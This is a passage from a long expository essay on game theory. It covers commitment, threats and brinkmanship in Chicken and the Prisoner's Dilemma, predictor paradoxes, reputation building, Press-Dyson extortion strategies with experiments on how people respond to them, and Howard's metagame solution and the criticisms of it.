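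Schelling points out that threats often fail to control madmen. A reputation for irrationality therefore helps a driver whom others are trying to threaten, but it might hurt a leader in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the follower needs to believe that the leader will respond to cooperation.

### How firmly the follower must believe the threat

A follower may suspect that the leader still has a steering wheel. Suppose both drivers act at the same moment, and the follower believes with probability q that the leader will go straight. It expects

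- from swerving: qS + (1 − q)R = 3 − 1.5q
- from going straight: qP + (1 − q)T = 3.5 − 2.5q

Swerving is better when q(S − P) is greater than (1 − q)(T − R), or

q > (T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P)).

The follower gains T − R, the numerator, by going straight if the leader swerves, and S − P by swerving if the leader goes straight. Both are 0.5 in the standard game, so the threshold is 1/2. If the payoff from a crash is −10, S − P rises to 11.5 and the threshold falls to about 4%. The follower then swerves even if it thinks the threat is almost certainly a bluff.

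This calculation supposes that a bluffing leader will swerve whatever the follower does. A bluffer who can watch the follower and react in time is harder to deal with, because it will dodge a follower who goes straight but take advantage of one who swerves. The follower then gets S by swerving, whether or not the leader is bluffing. If b is the probability that the leader is truly bound, going straight earns the follower bP + (1 − b)T, and it swerves only if

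b > (T − S)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs this is 80%. The follower hopes to exploit the leader's ability to dodge at the last moment, so the leader would prefer to give it up.

| Value of a crash | Belief needed if a bluffer always swerves | Belief needed if a bluffer can dodge | Chance of the follower swerving that makes committing worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| −10 | 4% | 15% | 85% |
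| −100 | 0.5% | 2% | 98% |

A worse crash makes the follower easier to deter, but it also does more harm to the leader if the leader carries out its threat. If the leader has really thrown away the wheel, it can't swerve, so a worse crash only strengthens the threat. If it has only announced that it will go straight, a worse crash also gives the follower more reason to doubt that it will.

Instead of threatening a certain crash, a leader can commit to a *risk* of one. The smallest risk that will make the follower swerve is (T − S)/(T − P), the same as for a bluffer who can dodge. With a crash worth −10, a 15% risk is enough. The leader still gets T if the follower swerves, and the expected damage is lower if the follower misjudges the situation. Schelling devotes a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* to this idea, "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance". *We haven't got but one more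 day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2019) models the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the standard example of such brinkmanship, as a game of Chicken that unfolds over time.

If a crash is no worse than yielding alone, the threat to go straight gives the opponent no reason to yield. The British game show *Golden Balls* ended with two contestants each choosing to split or steal a jackpot. A contestant whose opponent stole got nothing, whether he split or stole. S and P were therefore equal, and the threshold was 100%. In one well-known episode, a contestant insisted that he would steal, but promised to share the money after the show if the other contestant split. The threat alone would have left the other contestant indifferent between splitting and stealing. The promise gave him a reason to split. He did, and so did the first contestant.

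### Opponents who can predict the leader's move

A driver doesn't need to throw out the steering wheel if the opponent can predict its choice. Suppose the opponent always predicts correctly and best-responds. If the driver decides to swerve, the opponent will go straight and the driver will get 1.5. If the driver decides to go straight, the opponent will swerve and the driver will get 3.5. A driver that knows it faces a perfect predictor should therefore go straight, which leaves the predictor with the lower payoff.

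The political scientist Steven Brams, in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983), calls this the paradox of omniscience and imagines a superior being playing against an ordinary person. The person must know that the being is omniscient, or they might swerve out of caution. Brams counts 78 essentially different games in which two players each have two actions and strictly rank the four outcomes. In six of them, including Chicken, omniscience gives the person their best outcome at the superior being's expense, even though neither player has an action that is always best. In two more, the person gets only their second-best outcome, and another outcome would have been better for both players.

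Brams's remedy is to change the rules so that the players' initial choices determine only a starting point. The players can then take turns moving away from it, thinking several moves ahead. *Game theory and omniscience* replies that the paradox has no resolution in "normal games". The two positions are compatible if the new rules amount to a new game. The new rules would be little help against a driver with no steering wheel, who can't make any further moves.

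The forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* starts from a puzzle that Soares and Fallenstein described in 2015. A human and a machine that can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human reasons that the machine will predict whatever they write, so they write 9. The machine predicts this and writes 1, because anything higher would earn it nothing.

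The post shrinks the range to between 0 and 3, so the only serious options are 1 and 2. A commenter points out that, despite the post's title, this game is much closer to Chicken than to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the best reply to a greedy opponent is to give way. It differs slightly from Chicken because a player who writes 1 gets $1 whether the other writes 1 or 2.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If it is right with probability p, the post calculates that writing 2 earns 2p on average and writing 1 always earns 1, so the human should write 2 whenever p is above one half. The same calculation for Chicken gives

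- from going straight: pT + (1 − p)P = 1 + 2.5p
- from swerving: pS + (1 − p)R = 3 − 1.5p

and going straight is again better when p exceeds 50%. This depends on how bad a crash is, however. With a crash worth −10, the predictor must be right more than 87% of the time before it is safe to rely on its giving way.

The commenters disagree about why the predictor loses. One objects that the human made no binding commitment. Another answers that the effect is the same, because the predictor knows the human won't yield and so has no reason to hold out. A third compares the human to a rock resting on an accelerator, which can beat any intelligent driver. Some commenters think this shows that stupidity can be an advantage. Others say the rock has an advantage because it has nothing to lose, or that it can't win at all because it has no preferences.

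The predictor loses because it best-responds to what it predicts, as in the last row of the table of rules. None of these explanations requires prediction itself to be a handicap. A predictor that went straight whatever it foresaw would get 3.5 against any opponent who knew this and preferred swerving to crashing. One commenter asks why the machine doesn't turn itself into an agent that always writes 9. It could, but like any other leader, it would have to do so before the human decided, and the human would have to know.

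### Reputation as a commitment device

A leader who plays many opponents in turn may be able to establish a threat through its record. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) studies a long-lived player who meets a succession of short-lived ones. Each short-lived player plays once, after seeing all earlier play, and best-responds to what it expects. The long-lived player is probably free to choose in every round, but there is a small chance that it is a committed type who always takes the same action.

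Fudenberg and Levine prove that if the long-lived player is patient enough, it earns nearly as much in every equilibrium as it could by publicly binding itself to that action. It only has to imitate the committed type for long enough to convince the others. In Chicken this works as follows:

1. The leader goes straight in every round.
2. A follower goes straight only if it thinks that the leader will do so with probability 1/2 or less.
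3. If the leader then goes straight anyway, it has done something to which the follower gave a probability of at most 1/2, but which a committed type was certain to do. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the leader is committed at least doubles.
4. After enough crashes, this probability exceeds 1/2, and every later follower swerves.

Suppose followers initially think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the leader is committed. After nine crashes, they put the chance at 51% or more, so at most nine followers will ever go straight. Even if those nine come first, a leader who values each round 1% less than the one before averages at least 3.28 per round. This minimum approaches 3.5, or T, as the leader becomes more patient. If a crash is worth −10 instead, each crash multiplies the followers' estimate by at least 24, so at most two followers will go straight.

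In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same theorem doesn't guarantee the leader more than P. Each follower plays only once and doesn't care how the leader will treat later followers, so it defects against either fixed action. The leader's most valuable reputation is therefore for always defecting, which earns only 1.

The leader would do better with a reputation for the mirror policy, but this is harder to establish, even if the leader can see each follower's move before responding. If a follower doubts that the leader will reward cooperation, it defects, and the leader defects in return. An ordinary selfish leader would also defect, so later followers learn nothing about whether this one rewards cooperation. In Chicken, a follower who doubts the threat goes straight, and the leader can then show that the threat was real by crashing. A reputation for carrying out threats is therefore easier to build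 than one for keeping promises, because followers who doubt the leader test its threats but not its promises.

The small initial doubt matters if the leader acts last and everyone knows which follower is the final one. The economist Reinhard Selten posed this problem as the chain-store paradox, in which a company with shops in many towns faces one potential competitor after another. A price war would hurt the company too, so it will tolerate the last competitor. The next-to-last competitor knows that a price war can't deter the last one, so it enters as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier competitor, back to the first. A slight chance that the company is the kind that always fights can block this reasoning, because the company then has a reputation to protect.

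Fudenberg and Levine's result requires a leader who survives its crashes and followers who have no future interactions to consider. Nuclear powers satisfy neither condition, because a country might not survive one failed threat and each side has a reputation to build by standing firm. Kahn, quoted in The New York Review of Books' review of *On Escalation*, feared that after enough successful confrontations, "the hypothetical danger of war may look less real" than the gains from winning another. He thought the probability of war from playing Chicken "once too often" might be very high.

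## How much a leader can take from a best responder

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mirror policy gives the follower 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The follower would still cooperate for much less than 3, so a leader who cares only about its own payoff can keep part of the difference.

### Which outcomes a leader can induce

A leader who sees the follower's action before responding can pick the outcome it wants, promise to play its part if the follower does the same, and threaten to answer every other action in whatever way hurts the follower most. Write a* and b* for the leader's and follower's actions in the outcome the leader wants, and u for the follower's payoff. The follower will go along if

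u(a*, b*) > max over b ≠ b* of [min over a of u(a, b)].

The minimum is the lowest payoff the leader can give a follower who plays b, and the maximum is the most the follower can then get by disobeying.

Chang and Luh (1984), in *Derivation of Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Single-Stage Stackelberg Games*, prove a version of this rule and call the outcomes that a leader can bring about the inducible region. If the harshest punishment for every other action doesn't make the follower choose b*, no milder punishment will. The leader therefore only has to find its favourite outcome in the region. When two actions are equally good for the follower, Chang and Luh assume that it takes the one worse for the leader. An outcome on the edge of the region may then be out of reach, but the leader can get as close to it as it likes.

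In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rule gives these results:

| Leader | Follower | Follower gets | Worst the leader can impose on its other action | Can the leader induce it? | Leader gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 1 | Yes | 3 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0 | 1 | No | 5 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 5 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the leader can't induce its favourite outcome, in which it defects and the follower cooperates, because the follower can always get at least 1 by defecting. In Chicken, the leader can get the follower to swerve while it goes straight, because the follower gets 1.5 by swerving alone and only 1 if both go straight.

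Engineers and economists have studied the same kind of rule. Ho, Luh and Muralidharan (1981), in *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability*, describe a "reversed" Stackelberg problem in which the leader announces its strategy first but acts second. They apply it to electricity pricing and the design of organisations. Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn call this the reverse Stackelberg game in their survey, and note that control theorists often call it an incentive problem.

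They add that the follower's action may give the leader useful information. Suppose a government wants to split the cost of a public project according to how much each participant benefits. It can't check their reports, so they have a reason to understate their benefits. But the government can announce a rule, based on those reports, that makes honesty their best choice.

### Rewarding cooperation only some of the time

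A leader in the Prisoner's Dilemma can earn more than 3 by randomising. Suppose it always defects against a defector, but cooperates with a cooperator only with probability p. The follower expects 3p from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates if p exceeds (P − S)/(R − S), or 1/3. The same threshold applies to a follower who doubts that the mirror policy is in force, because the gamble is the same.

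When the follower cooperates, the leader's expected payoff is pR + (1 − p)T = 5 − 2p. As p falls towards 1/3, this rises towards 13/3, or about 4.33, and the follower's payoff falls towards 1. Compared with the mirror policy, the leader gains up to 1.33 and the follower loses up to 2. No other rule can give the leader more, because the follower can always secure at least 1, and 13/3 is the most the leader can get from any mixture of outcomes that gives the follower at least 1.

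The leader has to keep p above 1/3. At exactly 1/3, the follower gets the same payoff from either action, and if the follower defects, the leader gets 1 instead of 4.33. Even at 34%, the follower gains only 0.02 by cooperating, so a small mistake or a little resentment could lead it to defect. At 40%, the follower gains 0.2 by cooperating, and the leader still gets 4.2.

The leader also needs to know more about the follower to use this rule than to use the mirror policy. If the follower convinces the leader that mutual defection gives the follower 2 instead of 1, the leader will set p just above 2/3, and the follower will get about 2.

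### The 51 per cent policy

Stiennon's post *My take on higher-order game theory* proposes a similar rule with a different number. The leader commits to cooperating with a probability equal to 51% of the follower's. According to the post, the follower then always cooperates, and the leader cooperates 51% of the time. Why isn't 34% enough?

This leader responds to the follower's *probability* of cooperating, q, and not to the action the follower ends up taking. Suppose the leader cooperates with probability pq, and each player's action is an independent random draw. The follower expects

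q·pq·R + q(1 − pq)S + (1 − q)pq·T + (1 − q)(1 − pq)P = 1 − q + 4pq − pq².

The follower can now cooperate most of the time and hope that its occasional defections coincide with the leader's cooperation. Suppose it defects one time in a hundred. Each defection gains it 2 if the leader cooperates and 1 if the leader defects, or 1 + p on average. But the leader also cooperates p fewer times in a hundred, and the follower loses 3 each time. To deter the occasional defection, 3p must be at least 1 + p, so p must be at least 1/2.

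| Leader's multiplier p | Follower's best q | Leader earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 50% | 2.75 | 1.08 |
| 40% | 75% | 3.48 | 1.23 |
| 50% | 100% | 4.00 | 1.50 |
| 51% | 100% | 3.98 | 1.53 |
| 100% | 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 |

At exactly 50%, full cooperation is still the follower's best choice, but cooperating 90% of the time would lower its payoff by only 0.005. The extra percentage point in Stiennon's policy gives a small margin.

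A leader who sees the follower's action can therefore earn almost 4.33, while one who responds to the probability in this way can earn at most 4. The thresholds differ only because the follower gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector. Stiennon notes that the exact numbers depend on the payoffs.

### The nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma

Appel's post *Confusions re* adds a third action to the Prisoner's Dilemma, firing a nuclear weapon, which gives both players by far their worst outcome. Suppose both get −100 if either fires. Against an opponent who gives in to threats, Appel's policy is to defect if the opponent cooperates and fire if the opponent defects.

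The follower gets 0 by cooperating and −100 by doing anything else, so it cooperates and the leader gets 5. This leaves the follower worse off than if both had defected. Without the weapon, the leader couldn't push the follower below 1. With it, the leader can hold the follower to −100 whatever the follower does, so the leader can induce any outcome in which nobody fires.

If the follower thinks the leader will really fire with probability b, and otherwise expects mutual defection, its expected payoff from defecting is 1 − 101b. So b only has to be more than 1/101, or about 1%, for the follower to give in.

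The threat requires much more confidence in the follower, because it earns the leader more than the mirror policy only if the follower gives in more than 98.1% of the time. Ho and colleagues warn that severe penalties may also hurt the leader and so may not be believable. As in Chicken, the leader could threaten only a risk of disaster. If the follower defected, the leader would fire with a probability of 2% and otherwise defect. A defecting follower would then expect −1.02, which is still worse than the 0 it gets by giving in. If the threat failed, the leader would also expect −1.02 instead of −100.

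### Extortion in the repeated game

When the Prisoner's Dilemma repeats and both players act at once in each round, the leader can respond only to earlier rounds. This turns out to be enough. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered strategies that remember only the previous round and yet enforce the following relation over a long game, whatever the follower does:

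leader's average payoff − P = χ × (follower's average payoff − P).

The number χ is the extortion factor. When χ is 3, the leader takes three quarters of what the players together earn above the mutual defection payoff.

To build such a strategy, the leader calculates this quantity for each possible result of the previous round:

φ × [(leader's payoff − P) − χ × (follower's payoff − P)].

Here φ is a positive number small enough to keep all the probabilities between 0 and 1. If the leader cooperated in the previous round, it adds the quantity to 1 to get its probability of cooperating next. If it defected, it adds the quantity to 0. With a factor of 3 and φ = 1/26, the strategy is:

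| Previous round | Value in square brackets | Leader's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 | 11/13 |
| Leader cooperated, follower defected | −1 − 3 × 4 = −13 | 1/2 |
| Leader defected, follower cooperated | 4 − 3 × (−1) = 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 − 3 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

The quantity is the expected change in the leader's cooperation from one round to the next. Over a long game, these changes must average zero, because cooperation can't keep rising or falling. The value in square brackets must then average zero too, which is the relation the leader wanted to enforce. Press and Dyson derive this by setting a determinant to zero, so they call these zero-determinant strategies. Tit for tat is the special case with a factor of 1.

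The follower can raise its own payoff only by raising the leader's even more. Its best reply is to cooperate in every round, which gives the leader about 3.73 and the follower about 1.91. As the ratio of the leader's gain to the follower's grows, the leader's payoff approaches 13/3, the same ceiling as in the single game, and the follower's approaches 1. Remembering more of the game doesn't help the follower.

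Press and Dyson also simulated a follower that changed its strategy in small steps, each of which raised its payoff. Against a leader using an extortion factor of 5, the follower reached full cooperation in all ten runs shown, where the leader earned 3.94 and the follower 1.59.

A follower who realises that the leader might change its strategy can refuse to cooperate, which may persuade the leader to accept a smaller share. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. But if the leader has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", refusing only costs the follower money.

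### Whether people yield

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested this on 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, without knowing that the opponent was a program or how long the game would last. Two programs were extortionate, with extortion factors of 3 and 1.5. The other two were generous: they always cooperated after mutual cooperation, sometimes cooperated after the student defected, and had an expected payoff no higher than the student's. Against all four, a student would earn the most by cooperating in every round.

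The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played against but less than the generous programs. They made €0.19 and €0.21 per round, while the generous programs made about €0.24. The students cooperated 34.2% of the time with extortionate programs and 67.7% of the time with generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous program.

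Resisting the harsher extortioner by cooperating 10% less often cost a student €0.011 per round and the program €0.029. Hilbe and colleagues think that many students were resisting unfairness, and more than half said that equality had influenced their decisions. The students may instead have had too little time to work out their best reply, but those who faced the generous programs did learn to cooperate, even though these programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reanalyses the experiment and also doubts that selfish learning can fully explain how people adapt.

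People yielded more when they had longer to learn and knew they were playing a computer. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) tested the harsher extortioner and the more generous program on 256 students. The games lasted 60 or 500 rounds, and only some students knew their opponent was a computer. Extortion beat generosity only in the long games with informed students, where it earned 2.94 per round and generosity earned 2.26.

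In those games, cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. The extortioner averaged 3.13 over the last 60 rounds, more than mutual cooperation yields but well below the 3.73 it would get from a perfect best responder. Long games didn't help extortion when the students were uninformed, which fits Press and Dyson's account. Refusing to cooperate makes sense against someone who might relent, and a student has less reason to expect a program to do so.

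Other experiments let people do the extorting. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, some players could win a €10 bonus for outdoing their partners. Their partners often defected in protest, but the extortioners didn't become more cooperative. Not counting the bonus, they earned less than the generous players in games without one.

Extortion was profitable without a bonus when players had the power to replace their partners. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one player faced two partners at once and could periodically replace one of them with someone sitting out. Of the 29 players with this power, 13 became extortioners. They earned 27.1 cents on average, compared with 22.1 cents for the others, while their partners earned 16.1 cents. When replacement wasn't possible, only one player practised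 extortion.

Milinski's review *Extortion* (2021) suggests that about 40% of people might be potential extortioners. This figure comes from experiments that gave people a special reason or opportunity to extort. In games between equals with no bonus, players tended to be generous.

A leader who rewards cooperation at random also has to let the opponent see the odds. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) studied a game in which the second player could profit by cooperating just often enough to keep the first player cooperating. Some first players saw how often their current opponent had cooperated in the past, while others saw only the opponent's last action.

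When the full record was visible, 34% of second players earned more than the payoff from mutual cooperation. The share rose to 59% in a version where players submitted their strategies in advance. When only the last action was visible, no second player earned more than that payoff. A first player who sees one defection can't tell whether the second player cooperates 75% of the time or never.

### Refusing to give in

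A leader can exploit a best-responding follower because the follower accepts any demand that leaves it even slightly better off than the alternative. If the leader knows that a follower will refuse a demand, it has no reason to make it. Appel calls a strategy of refusing such demands "coercion-proof" and places it one level above policy selection, because the player considers which reaction functions its opponent will pick when choosing how to respond to them.

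If a follower defects against any rule that gives it less than 3, a leader who knows this would get 1 by rewarding cooperation 34% of the time and 3 from the mirror policy, so it chooses the mirror policy. In the nuclear game, the leader would get −100 from the threat, so it again does better with the mirror policy. For the repeated game, *Outlearning extortioners* describes "unbending" strategies that make an extortioner offer a fair split if it adapts to raise its own payoff, but they don't work on an extortioner that has stopped adapting.

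A follower who would refuse a demand loses nothing if this deters the leader from making it. If the leader makes the demand anyway, the follower loses only 0.02 by refusing in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma when the reward is 34%, but loses 100 in the nuclear game. Mikhail Samin's post *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* recommends a policy that loses less, based on an idea of the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The follower gives in at random, with a probability just low enough that the leader would have done better with a fair proposal.

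Suppose two players divide $10 in the ultimatum game, and the responder considers $5 each to be fair. If the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than the $5 they would get from a fair split. The responder still gets $4 most of the time, whereas one who always refused unfair offers would get nothing.

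The same method works against any demand if the follower knows the leader's payoffs. Let G be what the leader gets if the follower gives in, L what it gets if the follower refuses, and F what it would get from a fair arrangement. The follower should give in with a probability below

(F − L)/(G − L).

If both players cooperating counts as fair, F is 3 in all of these games:

| Leader's demand | G | L | Follower gives in less than |
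|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: accept a 34% reward | 4.32 | 1 | 60% of the time |
| Chicken: swerve while the leader goes straight | 3.5 | 1 | 80% of the time |
| Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperate while the leader defects | 5 | −100 | 98.1% of the time |

The more a threat would hurt the leader, the more often the follower can give in while still leaving the leader worse off for threatening. In the nuclear game, if the follower gives in 98% of the time, a leader who threatens expects 2.9, less than the 3 it would get from the mirror policy. If the leader makes the threat anyway, the follower expects −2 instead of the −100 it would get by always refusing.

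But giving in every time would have earned the follower 0. Once the leader has committed, the follower does worse if there is any chance it will refuse, and here that chance also creates a 2% risk of disaster for both. Parfit's objection to refusing the coconut applies equally to this policy, because a disposition that deters threats can still require a harmful act when deterrence fails.

The policy also has to influence the leader before the leader commits. One commenter on Samin's post argues that while a target wants a policy of ignoring threats in order to deter them, the threatener likewise wants a policy of ignoring refusals so that the target will give in. Neither has an obvious claim to go first, and if both try to, they are in a commitment race.

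Another commenter asks what the follower should do about a boulder rolling towards its car. It should surely swerve, but that gives opponents a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin replies that the follower should swerve for a natural boulder but not for one that someone created to influence it. The follower must therefore know where the boulder came from, and a wrong guess could cause a crash or invite further threats.

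A follower must also distinguish threats from ordinary consequences. If a borrower stops paying a mortgage, the bank will repossess the house because that is in its interest, so a borrower who treats the bank's warning as a threat and ignores it will lose the house. A commenter proposes asking whether the side that gave the warning would be worse off carrying it out than if it had never given it. By this test, going straight in Chicken and firing the weapon are threats, but defecting against a defector under the mirror policy is not, because the leader would defect anyway.

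The 34% reward isn't a threat by this test either. The leader punishes defection only by defecting, which doesn't lower its own payoff, and it offers very little for cooperation. A follower who refused threats but accepted every other offer would still end up with 1.02. To get more, the follower needs a standard of fairness, which the leader may not share. If a proposer believes that $6 of the $10 is its fair share, a responder who believes in equal shares will still turn down about one such offer in six, leaving both with nothing.

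When bargaining runs over several rounds, a proposer can also start by demanding $9, which the responder accepts about half the time, and offer an equal split if refused. The proposer then expects about $7. The responder could prevent this by rejecting all later offers, but it would lose good deals whenever the other side had an honest reason to improve its offer.

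## Howard's metagames: choosing reactions to reactions

A follower who accepts some of the leader's rules and refuses others has its own rule, which assigns an action to each rule the leader might adopt. Nigel Howard made such responses part of the game in a 1966 paper and in the 1971 book *Paradoxes of Rationality*. Howard wanted to show that two rational players could cooperate even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once.

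A metagame is the game that would exist if one player chose its strategy knowing what the other had chosen. In the first step, A chooses a reaction to each of B's actions. In the second, B chooses a reaction to each of A's reactions. These steps correspond to the second and third rungs of Appel's ladder.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma in two steps

A has two actions and therefore four reaction functions. If B still chooses a plain action, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

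| A's rule | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Always defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Mirror policy | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Do the opposite | 5, 0 | 0, 5 |

The only equilibrium is for A to always defect and for B to defect. If A follows the mirror policy and B cooperates, both get 3, but A could then switch to always defecting and get 5. B couldn't respond, because it has chosen only an action.

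In the second step, B chooses a response to each of A's four rules. It has two possible responses to each, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 strategies. We can write each strategy as four letters, with C for cooperating and D for defecting, in the order of the rules above. DDCD then means "cooperate with the mirror policy and defect against everything else". The full table has 64 cells. These are four of its sixteen rows, with the equilibria in bold:

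| B's response | A always cooperates | A always defects | A mirrors | A does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDDD | 0, 5 | **1, 1** | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| DDCD | 0, 5 | 1, 1 | **3, 3** | 0, 5 |
| CDCD | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | **3, 3** | 0, 5 |
| CCCC | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |

Taylor (1987) writes out the whole table in *The Possibility of Cooperation* and shows that the other twelve rows contain no equilibria. Two of the three equilibria yield mutual cooperation and one yields mutual defection. In both cooperative equilibria, A follows the mirror policy. If A switched to always defecting, B would defect too, and A would get 1 instead of 3. B must also defect if A's policy is to do the opposite of what B does, or A could get 5 by switching to it. B's response to unconditional cooperation doesn't matter for the equilibrium, because A gains nothing by switching to that policy.

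Taylor expects B to choose DDCD over CDCD, because it earns 5 instead of 3 against an unconditional cooperator and never earns less. DDCD is B's best reply to each of A's four rules, so it is exactly how the argmax opponent plays. Howard's construction therefore pairs the mirror policy with the follower it was meant for. A leader needs a binding commitment to stop it from defecting once the follower has cooperated, but here B's response to a change of rule is enough to keep A from changing its rule.

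The table leaves out rules that cooperate only some of the time. If A could use them, B would have to refuse the exploitative ones to keep its payoff of 3.

Reversing the players' roles leads to mutual cooperation in the same way. Howard also proved that adding more steps, such as letting A respond to B's sixteen responses, produces no new equilibrium outcomes.

### Which outcomes are stable in Chicken

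Howard also had a test that doesn't require writing out these tables. An outcome is stable for a player if, whenever that player departs from it, the other could respond so that the departing player is no better off. An outcome that is stable for both players is a metaequilibrium. The test resembles Chang and Luh's condition for what a leader can induce, but it applies to both players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are metaequilibria. The other two outcomes are not, because the player who gets 0 can secure at least 1 by defecting.

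In Chicken, three outcomes pass. The last column shows how many pairs of rules produce each outcome in equilibrium when A has four rules and B has sixteen responses.

| Outcome | Payoffs | What happens to a driver who departs from it | Stable? | Pairs of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | Gets 1 if the other driver also goes straight | Yes | 2 |
| A goes straight, B swerves | 3.5, 1.5 | A can only lose; B gets 1 if A keeps going | Yes | 8 |
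| A swerves, B goes straight | 1.5, 3.5 | B can only lose; A gets 1 if B keeps going | Yes | 2 |
| Crash | 1, 1 | Gets at least 1.5 by swerving | No | 0 |

The test doesn't determine which of Chicken's three stable outcomes will occur. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Howard could dismiss mutual defection because both players prefer mutual cooperation. Ishii (2012), in *Observable Actions*, doubts that players can always be relied on to reach the outcome that is better for both. Even if they could, that wouldn't settle Chicken, because none of its three stable outcomes is better for both drivers than another.

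Taylor's reason for preferring DDCD selects an outcome in Chicken, but the outcome depends on who has which role. Giving the best reply to each of A's rules never earns B less than any other response would. If A expects B to do this, A always goes straight and gets 3.5, and if the roles are reversed, B gets 3.5. Having more responses to choose from is therefore a disadvantage in Chicken, because the driver who can adapt to the other's rule gives way.

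Mutual swerving also relies on a doubtful threat. To deter A from always going straight, B must be prepared to go straight too, although swerving would earn it 1.5 instead of 1. Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel developed Howard's work into a method called conflict analysis, which Ille (2013) reviews in *The Theory of Conflict Analysis*. Under the method's test of sequential stability, a response deters a departure only if the responding player gains by responding that way. Mutual cooperation passes this test in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player whose partner defects gains by defecting too. Mutual swerving fails it in Chicken, but conflict analysis can still count mutual swerving as stable on the weaker ground that both drivers might switch to going straight at the same moment and crash.

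### The dispute over whether this solves the Prisoner's Dilemma

The mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport brought Howard's theory to a wide audience in *Scientific American* in 1967. He had earlier suggested that two rational players in identical positions must choose alike and should therefore cooperate. According to J. V. Howard (1988), Rapoport did not press the point and later supported the metagame solution. That solution was attractive because each player could pursue its own interest and still reach the outcome that was better for both.

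R. J. Harris objected in 1969 that the conditional strategies weren't in the original game. Bell (1972), in *The Cybernetics of nonzero sum games*, agrees and imagines the district attorney asking the first prisoner whether he confesses. The first prisoner replies that he does, unless the second prisoner's policy is to confess if and only if the first does. The second prisoner then tells the attorney that this is his policy. The first answer is DDCD and the second is the mirror policy. Together they mean that neither prisoner confesses, but an attorney who wants a confession has no reason to accept them.

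Rapoport answered that game theory always relies on a referee to turn strategies into moves, so the referee has no new role in the metagame. A strategy for chess is a complete plan that a referee could carry out for the player. But chess players see each other's moves, so such a plan can respond to them. The prisoners see neither each other's moves nor each other's conditional strategies, so a referee who matched those strategies would give them information they lack in the original game.

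Taylor makes a similar objection. If one player's action really depends on the other's, that player in effect chooses second, and the players no longer choose independently. If an outsider could enforce such rules, the players could agree to cooperate and would not need metagames. Taylor also finds Howard inconsistent about what the rules represent. In some passages the players bargain or observe each other's choices, while in others they only predict those choices and act as if they had observed them.

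The difference matters because a prediction doesn't change when the other player secretly changes its rule. Suppose B correctly predicts that A will follow the mirror policy, and cooperates. If A then decides to defect regardless, B still cooperates and A gets 5, so nothing deters A from switching. The players are back at the first step of the construction, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Robinson (1975), in *Critique and comment. Prisoner's Dilemma*, likewise concludes that if either player persuades the other to cooperate by metagame reasoning, the persuader can do better by defecting, which recreates the original dilemma.

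But B doesn't have to detect every change of rule. Suppose it always recognises the mirror policy and detects a switch to defection with probability d. A expects 5(1 − d) + d = 5 − 4d from switching and 3 from keeping the mirror policy, so it keeps the policy if d exceeds one half. Gauthier's constrained maximiser faces the same condition if followers always trust it. The objection is decisive for prisoners in separate cells, but not for players who can inspect each other's contracts or computer programs.

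Howard's *Prisoner's Dilemma: The Solution by General Metagames* (1976) calls the solution "descriptive, not normative", meaning that it is meant to explain why people cooperate, not to recommend that they do. This avoids the charge of giving prisoners bad advice but requires evidence about how people behave. Four years earlier, Bell saw no clear evidence that the theory described anything. In at least nine experiments that used the same payoffs, players typically cooperated 20–40% of the time over about 40 rounds. If 30% of players cooperated independently of one another, 42% of pairs would have one cooperator and one defector, which Howard's test rules out. This comparison is rough because real players in repeated games can respond to earlier rounds. But the theory also allows both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which makes it hard to test.

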